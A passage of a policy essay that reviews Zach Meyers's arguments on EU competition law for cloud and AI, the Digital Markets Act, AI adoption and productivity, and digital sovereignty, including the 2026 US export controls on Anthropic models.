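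The provider may also raise its other prices to make up for the lost fees. Customers that never wanted to move would then pay more for no benefit. Gans, Hervé and Masri predicted this in 2023, although their analysis assumes that the cloud market is competitive. Manganelli and Schnurr worried in 2024 that small cloud providers would find it harder to absorb the cost of transfers, and preferred regulating the fees to abolishing them.

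Meyers and Bourreau give more weight to a 2024 model by Biglaiser, de Cornière, Crémer and Mantovani, in which a dominant provider competes with a small one. The ban makes customers better off, but only if switching costs are not too high. It also leads more customers to switch, in both directions. Total welfare, which includes the providers' profits, falls because the dominant provider loses more than the customers gain.

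Meyers and Bourreau take this as support for the ban. It does support the ban if the aim is to help customers, but not if a euro of lost profit counts as much as a euro saved by customers. The condition about switching costs is also a problem for their wider position. Abolishing the fee does little for customers if the engineering costs of switching are still too high, and Meyers and Bourreau hesitate to regulate those costs.

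### Meyers and the Digital Markets Act

Meyers has supported applying the DMA to old, entrenched platforms but has been wary of applying it to new ones. In *Taming 'Big Tech'*, Meyers (2021) wanted the Commission to designate only companies that were already entrenched, while the draft law also covered companies that might soon become entrenched. Meyers objected that if a market naturally tends towards one winner, restricting the current leader just helps another company to win. To keep such a market open, the Commission would probably have to regulate every platform in it.

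In the 2022 paper, Meyers applied the same idea within each company. He wanted firm rules for core platforms such as Google's search engine, even if they made services less convenient for a while. For newer services that a gatekeeper attaches to its platform, he would ban only conduct that shut out competitors entirely or seriously restricted consumers' choice, and leave the rest to competition law. He would also let the Commission grant exemptions where a rule seriously harmed consumers.

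In CEPA's *Will Europe's DMA promote gatekeeper competition?* (2024), Meyers pointed to examples of what he had feared. Apple would have to offer iPhone users a choice of browsers, which might send them to Google's Chrome, already the most popular browser. The ban on favouring one's own services in search results could also discourage Google from challenging Microsoft Office or Facebook. Meyers praised the Commission for leaving Bing and Microsoft's Edge browser out of the DMA's rules.

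The DMA barely covered AI when Meyers and Bourreau examined it in 2025. Cloud computing is on its list of services, but the Commission had not designated any cloud service. Designation would not have changed much, because the duty to give businesses non-discriminatory access does not apply to cloud. It was also unclear how the ban on self-preferencing would apply to a platform where businesses choose AI models. AI models are not on the list. The DMA covers AI mainly when a gatekeeper builds it into a regulated service such as a browser, or when an AI agent counts as a "virtual assistant", which is on the list.

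France, Germany and the Netherlands were preparing to ask for broader coverage. Meyers and Bourreau saw some merit in a review but wanted any change to focus on incumbents that use AI or cloud to protect their existing power.

### Would competition law act in time?

The case for ex post enforcement under ordinary competition law is that the same conduct can help or harm competition. For example, a cloud company that lists its own AI model first on its platform does little damage if other developers can easily reach customers elsewhere, but may drive them out of business if they can't. A fixed ban would treat both cases alike. Combining two products can also be an improvement, as when phone makers added cameras.

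One objection is that the authority will act too late, a point Meyers has made himself. In *How the Digital Markets Act can tame big tech* (Encompass, 2021), he predicted that the Commission's case about Apple's treatment of music apps would "drag on for years", with appeals to follow. An AI start-up could run out of money long before such a case ended.

Meyers and Bourreau accept that authorities acted too late in older digital markets, but think AI is less likely to end up with a single winner. Social networks get better as more people join, so users tend to join the largest one. It is not clear that AI models improve in this way, and smaller developers can learn from larger models. The case for waiting depends heavily on this forecast. If it is wrong, the main protection left will be the slow procedure that Meyers criticised in 2021.

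### What the Commission has done since

The Commission opened three investigations into cloud under the existing DMA in November 2025, according to IE CGC's *The DMA Meets the Cloud* (2026). Two examined whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers. The third examined whether the DMA's duties suit cloud, a question Meyers and Bourreau had already raised.

In April 2026 the Commission published its first review of the DMA. It decided it was too early to amend the law, but said cloud might need "targeted changes" to the existing duties, as Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* explains. Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act* reports that many of those consulted were disappointed that the Commission had still not designated a cloud provider. The Commission was also considering whether some AI systems count as virtual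 assistants, according to TechSpot's *EU is considering new rules for cloud and AI*.

R Street Institute's *House of Contradictions* (2026) reports that by July the Commission was finalising measures that would make gatekeepers share search data with AI chatbots and open features of their mobile operating systems to other companies. These measures regulate established markets to open a new one, which is close to what Meyers had recommended.

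Critics disagree about whether this is enough. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said the Commission was failing to adapt the DMA to new threats. CCIA, a technology industry lobby group, took the opposite view. *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous 'Taxonomy Trap'* (Peters, 2026) presents a study recommending that the EU rely on ordinary competition law for generative AI. Meyers and Bourreau mostly recommend the same.

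### The forecast and the market of late 2026

About eighteen months after the two papers, their optimism about competition and prices in AI has held up well. The lead still changes hands. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October 2026, but by mid-November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Prices have also fallen quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the exam-marking company can buy last year's quality for less than a tenth of last year's price.

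Less encouragingly, few firms compete at the frontier. In mid-November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places. Google is a hyperscaler, and the other two have relied on hyperscalers for money and computing power. Thousands of other models are useful for cheaper or more specialised work, but they put less pressure on the leaders when a customer needs the best model available.

Developers still publish open models, but the best ones now come from China and are some months behind the leading models. Meyers and Bourreau warned Europe not to dismiss Chinese developers as competitors, and that advice looks better now than it did then. Reuters reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. A Chinese developer could also keep its next model closed, and European authorities would have little influence over that decision.

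The AI market has three leaders that keep overtaking each other, which fits Meyers's 2024 argument about rivalry among large firms better than the 2025 picture of a large and varied field. Losing one leader would also matter much more when there are so few. In 2025, Meyers and Bourreau thought authorities were right not to block mergers between AI firms, but said that a much more consolidated market could justify closer scrutiny. The market already seems consolidated enough for that to apply to a merger between any two of the three leaders.

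## Can Europe gain from AI it did not invent?

The leading AI companies are American, but Meyers has argued since 2023 that Europe can still benefit greatly by using their technology well. Meyers and Springford noted that services make up about 70% of the EU's employment and output, and that European service firms are less productive than American ones. European companies also adopt new technology about 10 to 15 years later than American ones. A technology raises productivity across an economy only as ordinary businesses take it up, a process economists call diffusion. An accountant in Lyon who drafts reports faster saves the same time whether the software comes from Paris or San Francisco. Where a model was built therefore matters little for productivity, and slow adoption is the bigger worry.

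Meyers and Springford supported this with two historical examples. At the end of the 19th century, American industry concentrated on applying European inventions, and the US economy did very well. The second example, computing, is a warning that the gains can be slow. The first personal computer, the Kenbak-1, went on sale in 1971, but business computing did not visibly raise American productivity growth until 1995. Europe, where key industries invested less in computing, never had the same jump. Meyers and Springford hoped that AI would spread faster because most companies can use it without building new infrastructure.

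The 19th-century comparison leaves out the risk of losing access to a foreign technology, which became important in 2026. An American steelworks that had learned the Bessemer process, an English invention, could keep using it whatever Britain later decided, but a company that rents an American model over the internet can lose access overnight. Meyers and Springford accepted that foreign suppliers could be a problem if too many were in one country, especially a rival. They thought there was enough variety among suppliers, although 73% of large models in development at the time were American.

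Meyers and Springford mostly proposed ways to make businesses less hesitant to adopt AI. They wanted subsidised training and more visas for skilled workers, because more than 70% of EU businesses said that a shortage of staff with digital skills held back their investment in computing. They also proposed research grants, tax incentives for companies that adopt AI, and official guidance on how existing laws apply to it. A company may not know, for example, who owns text that an AI system wrote, or who is liable if it is defamatory.

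Adoption has since sped up. Only 8% of EU enterprises used any form of AI in 2021. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put the figure at 13.48% in its January 2025 release and at 20% for 2025. These surveys count a company that uses AI to translate a few emails the same as one that has reorganised its business around it. Meyers (2025) noted in *European Economic Growth in the Age of AI*, a paper for IE University in Spain, that only a minority of uses of generative AI delivered meaningful value to the companies that tried them.

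### Draghi and the productivity gap

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank (ECB), made competitiveness a central subject in Brussels with a 2024 report. Meyers (2025), in *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?*, adopts Draghi's diagnosis that Europe's main economic problem is low productivity. The EU could also grow faster if people worked longer or it admitted more immigrants, but Meyers sees little political support for either, which leaves better use of technology.

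Draghi's report also poses a problem for Meyers. Draghi attributes almost all of the productivity gap with the United States to the American technology sector, and the ECB attributes two thirds of the gap to technology. If they are right, Europe is behind largely because it lacks technology companies like Google, and using their products better would close only part of the gap. Meyers replies that productivity outside the technology sector has also grown faster in the United States since 2014. Between 1995 and 2005, productivity in services grew by 3.2% a year in the United States and 0.9% in Europe, or about 37% and 9% over the decade. Meyers also cites research which found that firms using technology productively get more economic value from it than the firms that create it.

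This makes a good case for diffusion, but it doesn't show that Europe can do without technology companies of its own. Meyers agrees that Europe needs them and thinks adoption is the way to get them. European customers are cautious about new products, so start-ups move to the United States to find buyers. If European companies bought more AI, American suppliers would take most of the new sales at first, but European start-ups would have more reason to stay.

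### Is regulation to blame?

In the IE University paper, Meyers accepts that Europe's many rules contribute to its slow growth but doubts that they are the main cause. Europe's productivity began to fall behind in the 2000s, long before the GDPR or the AI Act. Many other developed countries, including some with a reputation for lighter rules, have done about as badly as the EU. And when Britain was still in the EU, American companies' British subsidiaries used computing better than local firms did under the same laws. Meyers concludes that management, company culture and access to capital probably matter more.

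The comparison with subsidiaries is the best of this evidence because it holds the law constant. But the study dates from 2010, before the EU's main digital laws, and a subsidiary can use methods that its parent developed under American rules. In surveys, American firms are more likely than European ones to call regulation an obstacle to investment, but European firms are more likely to call it a major obstacle.

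Meyers even wants more European regulation where it would replace differing national rules. A company that sells bookkeeping software across the EU may prefer one fairly strict European rule to 27 different national ones. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that barriers between member states have the same effect as a 110% tariff on services, and that lowering them to the American level would raise labour productivity by 7% over seven years. Meyers therefore prefers simplification to deregulation, and warns that radical changes would penalise companies that had invested to comply. He also expects AI agents to need additional rules, since they can enter into contracts and steer people's choices.

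### Research money and failing companies

The EU spends 2.13% of its GDP on research and development, compared with 3.45% in the United States and 2.58% in China. Public spending is similar in the EU and the United States, so the gap between them is mostly in business spending. Meyers blames part of it on how companies raise money. European companies get 89% of their financing from loans, compared with 25% for American companies. Banks prefer to lend to companies with collateral and steady earnings, and a start-up experimenting with AI usually has neither.

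Meyers would therefore let pension funds take somewhat more risk. EU pension funds hold about €2.7 trillion and invest 0.024% of it in European venture capital, or roughly €650 million. Raising that share to 1% would provide €27 billion. Savers would bear the losses if the extra money went to bad projects, so Meyers asks only for a modest change.

Meyers also makes a proposal that is harder to win support for. He wants governments to stop subsidising companies that have no path to recovery, and to make it easier to close or shrink a business. Few companies will work out how to profit from AI, so the economy gains most if those few can grow quickly and take customers from the rest, but in Europe the rest tend to survive. American employers lay off about 1% of the workforce every month, nearly ten times the German rate, and restructuring a company in some large EU countries costs an estimated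 ten times as much as in the United States.

Meyers's main example is the pandemic. The United States gave money directly to workers, many of whom moved to better jobs. European governments paid companies to keep their staff, even when there was no work for them. American productivity then grew much faster than Europe's. Part of that jump may be a statistical effect, because when restaurants lay off waiters, the people still at work are in more productive industries, and average output per hour rises although nobody has become more productive. But this does not explain why, on Meyers's figures, American growth later stayed above 2% a year while Europe's stayed at about 1%.

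Meyers wants Europe to follow Denmark, where companies can hire and fire easily and the unemployed get generous support, rather than copy American inequality. Making it easier to fire people is politically difficult because voters notice when a factory closes, but not when keeping it open stops another company from hiring its workers. Meyers also suggests that governments consider redistributive taxes or a universal basic income if the owners of capital take too much of the gains from AI.

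### Richer or safer?

If European businesses adopt AI faster, they will depend more on American suppliers for some years. Meyers has long opposed cutting those suppliers off. In March 2023 he published a paper called *Can the EU afford to drive out American cloud services?* That September, Meyers and Springford criticised a planned EU security certificate that would probably deny foreign cloud companies the top rating because their governments might demand access to data. They objected that the plan treated this one risk as decisive and ignored the rest. For example, a hospital could move its records to a provider that was beyond the reach of American courts but easier to hack.

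Donald Trump's return to office made the subject more urgent. In *Can digital sovereignty and European competitiveness be aligned?*, Meyers (2026) describes how EU leaders turned from Draghi's growth agenda towards economic security. In the 2025 CERRE paper, Meyers asks them to say which threats they mean and how likely each one is. On the threat of US government access to data, for example, Amazon reports that since at least 2020 it has not given the US government any business or government customer's data that was stored outside the United States. Meyers also considers a "kill switch", a US government order for American technology firms to stop serving Europe. He thinks this is unlikely because it would permanently damage trust in those firms, but too harmful to ignore.

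The paper compares four ways to become less vulnerable:

| Response | Meyers's assessment |
|---|---|
| Build a European version of everything, from chips to applications | Unrealistic. Its supporters put the cost at €300 billion, and a proposed EU fund has about €55 billion for digital technology |
| Build alternatives for a few sensitive services | Useful in narrow cases, such as security data |
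| Lead in technologies that other countries need | Best for growth, but governments must fund it for years and let bad bets fail |
| Make foreign suppliers provide safeguards | Possibly the cheapest, but builds no European industry |

Meyers recommends combining the last three. The safeguards could include encryption that hides data from the cloud company, or a European partner that takes over the service in an emergency. Neither gives full protection, because encrypting stored data does not protect everything a customer does in cloud software, and a contract cannot override American law. Meyers's preference for safeguards over exclusion suits Amazon and Microsoft, which already sell such "sovereign" services and were among the eight CERRE members that supported the paper.

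The case for leading in technologies that others need relies heavily on the example of ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines essential for producing advanced chips. In theory, Europe could answer a threat to its cloud services by threatening to stop sales of these machines. But Meyers notes that the harm from losing new machines would be felt far more slowly than the harm from losing the cloud. ASML also has 1,355 suppliers in North America, so Washington could retaliate against the company itself.

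In June 2026 the Commission proposed its Tech Sovereignty Package. Its main part, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would make governments rate their cloud uses by sensitivity and buy services with matching protection from foreign interference. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes a scheme with four levels. Foreign companies could still qualify for some levels, and the Commission expects the rules to exclude non-EU providers from only 1 to 10% of government cloud contracts.

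Meyers (2026), in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, objects that the Commission never chose between those two aims. The Act would protect a small part of public-sector computing and leave the rest of the economy exposed. It would also do little for European cloud companies. The Commission's recent purchase of sovereign cloud services was worth €180 million, while member states have agreements worth at least €10.8 billion with large American providers. To win the most sensitive contracts, a European provider would have to prove that no foreigner controls the development of any of its software, which few could do without much work. Many governments might also favour national companies, so none would become large enough to compete with Amazon.

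Meyers praises the Commission for starting with public purchases and not forcing private companies to buy worse products. *Europe's tech sovereignty package is about reducing risk not building strength*, Meyers's (2026) shorter article for Encompass, proposes measuring success instead by whether Europe creates technologies that the rest of the world cannot do without. That is a good long-term aim, but it does little to protect a ministry that loses its cloud service next year.

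Others judge the package differently. *The Case Against the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, calls it protectionism that would slow adoption further. cep's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* is more favourable, and points to plans outside cloud procurement, including Europe's first open factory for the most advanced chips, where pilot production would start between 2030 and 2033. Meyers replies that the support for chips and AI comes with little new money.

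### When Washington withheld the best models

The diffusion argument assumes that Europe can buy the best models, but for almost three weeks from 12 June 2026 it could not. The US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* reports that this was, by several accounts, the first export control on specific AI models.

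The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, though Meyers's article of 7 July still describes the ban as current. Mythos 5, which has fewer safety filters, returned in stages. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use it. International partners had to wait while Anthropic coordinated with Washington, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The EU waited three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

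For most businesses, the episode was a nuisance. A company that marks exams with Fable 5 could switch to an older model or another developer's, and its American competitors had lost Fable 5 too. Delayed access is a more serious problem for security. News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models are particularly good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. An American bank with early access to Mythos 5 could find and repair its weaknesses while a European bank was still waiting. The diffusion argument therefore applies to ordinary productivity, where a slightly worse model will usually do, but not where a delay of a few months is dangerous.

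The ban also weakens Meyers's reason for thinking a kill switch unlikely, because damage to an American company's reputation did not stop the government from acting. Meyers had warned in 2025 that the administration's interests differed from those of the technology companies. However, the government acted because it feared cyberattacks, and there is no sign that it wanted a concession from Europe. Washington may not need a formal ban next time, because Anthropic has agreed to let federal authorities test its new models before release.

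### The case for European models

European developers concluded from their dependence on others that Europe should keep developing its own AI. Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, quotes the head of DeepL, a German translation company, as saying "We need our own models". Arthur Mensch of Mistral, the French AI developer, warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on the most advanced AI. Both men have a commercial interest in this argument because they sell AI, but it may still be right.

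Social Europe's *Europe's Quest for Technological Sovereignty* also makes an economic argument, that skills and experience build on themselves, so a region without key technologies can fall further behind each year. Meyers expects European companies to learn by building products on foreign models. On the Social Europe view, they might learn to use those models well but never learn how to build one. Social Europe's *Europe Is Fighting the Wrong Tech Battle* adds that the EU should treat American control of technology as a threat, and that a programme of competitiveness and deregulation is too narrow a response.

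Meyers doubts that public money can close the gap. The Commission planned to spend €20 billion on "AI gigafactories", data centres for training models, while private companies in the United States announced a single project worth up to $500 billion. Training uses a lot of energy, which is expensive in Europe, and the market could move towards smaller models. Meyers would concentrate on industrial AI instead, because European companies have more than half of the world market for industrial automation. ASML's investment in Mistral may be a sign that European AI companies can compete in industrial AI.

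These are good reasons not to race the American companies, but Europe could aim for a fallback model instead. It would only have to be good enough to keep hospitals and banks running while the best models are unavailable. It could be a European model or an open one that someone has already downloaded, since a foreign government can't switch off a copy on a server in Frankfurt. Europe would need enough computing power of its own to run the model, which is a smaller task than training the world's best.

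In the 2025 paper, Meyers supported paying for a European alternative only if the use is sensitive, the foreign supplier is unreliable or the dependence is one-sided, other safeguards are inadequate, and a basic European product is feasible. He suggested cloud computing, payments, social media and digital advertising as candidates. After June 2026, the case for a European alternative seems at least as strong for AI used in cyber defence. Encryption and European data centres cannot help a customer whose supplier may no longer provide the model.

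### Influence abroad

Europe also tries to shape AI through its rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford popularised the term "Brussels effect" for the tendency of EU rules to change what companies and governments do elsewhere. Meyers links this effect to adoption because the more Europeans use a foreign model, the more its developer stands to lose by breaking EU law. This works only while the developer wants to sell its best product in Europe. EU law has less influence if the US government forbids the sale or the developer releases a weaker version in Europe.

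The effect can reach Britain even though it has left the EU. Meyers's July 2024 paper *In the UK's plans for AI, Brussels still looms large* argued that EU rules would still matter to British AI policy. A British company that sells exam-marking software to Irish universities must comply with the AI Act whatever British law requires. A looser British law would help the company only with products it sells outside the EU, and a conflicting one would make it do the compliance work twice.

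Meyers also thinks cooperation on technical standards spreads European norms, citing the 81% of standards from CENELEC, Europe's electrical standards body, that match global ones. But the figure does not show who influenced whom. European experts may have persuaded the rest of the world, or CENELEC may have adopted what an international committee had already written. Either way, companies save money by designing to one standard.

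The American government has threatened to retaliate against EU digital rules. In July 2025, according to the Centre for European Reform's summary, Meyers urged Brussels to keep digital policy out of its trade talks with the United States. He said the EU should change its rules to become more competitive, not to satisfy Trump as Britain had done with some of its digital policies. He also warned American technology companies in January that enlisting Trump would backfire globally as well as in Europe.

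The same amendment can serve either purpose. Dropping a reporting duty that costs companies a lot and protects nobody would help European businesses, whatever Washington thinks. But dropping it in exchange for lower tariffs would also teach Washington that threats work. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the EU would have made the change anyway.

The EU mostly gave way on trade. Meyers criticised it for accepting new American tariffs in 2025 without retaliating or using its Anti-Coercion Instrument, which lets it respond to economic threats with tariffs or by excluding a country's firms from public contracts. The EU held firmer on digital law, and the Commission opened its cloud investigations that November. The late standards would probably have delayed the AI Act in 2026 even without American pressure.

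The sovereignty package looks more like a concession. Blancato (2026) writes in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package Policy Brief* that a "Buy European" requirement for public contracts was toned down to avoid more tension with the United States, although lawmakers can still strengthen it. Even here, US pressure is hard to separate from other motives. Meyers wants Brussels to resist Washington, but he also thinks a broad requirement of this kind could leave European customers with worse technology.
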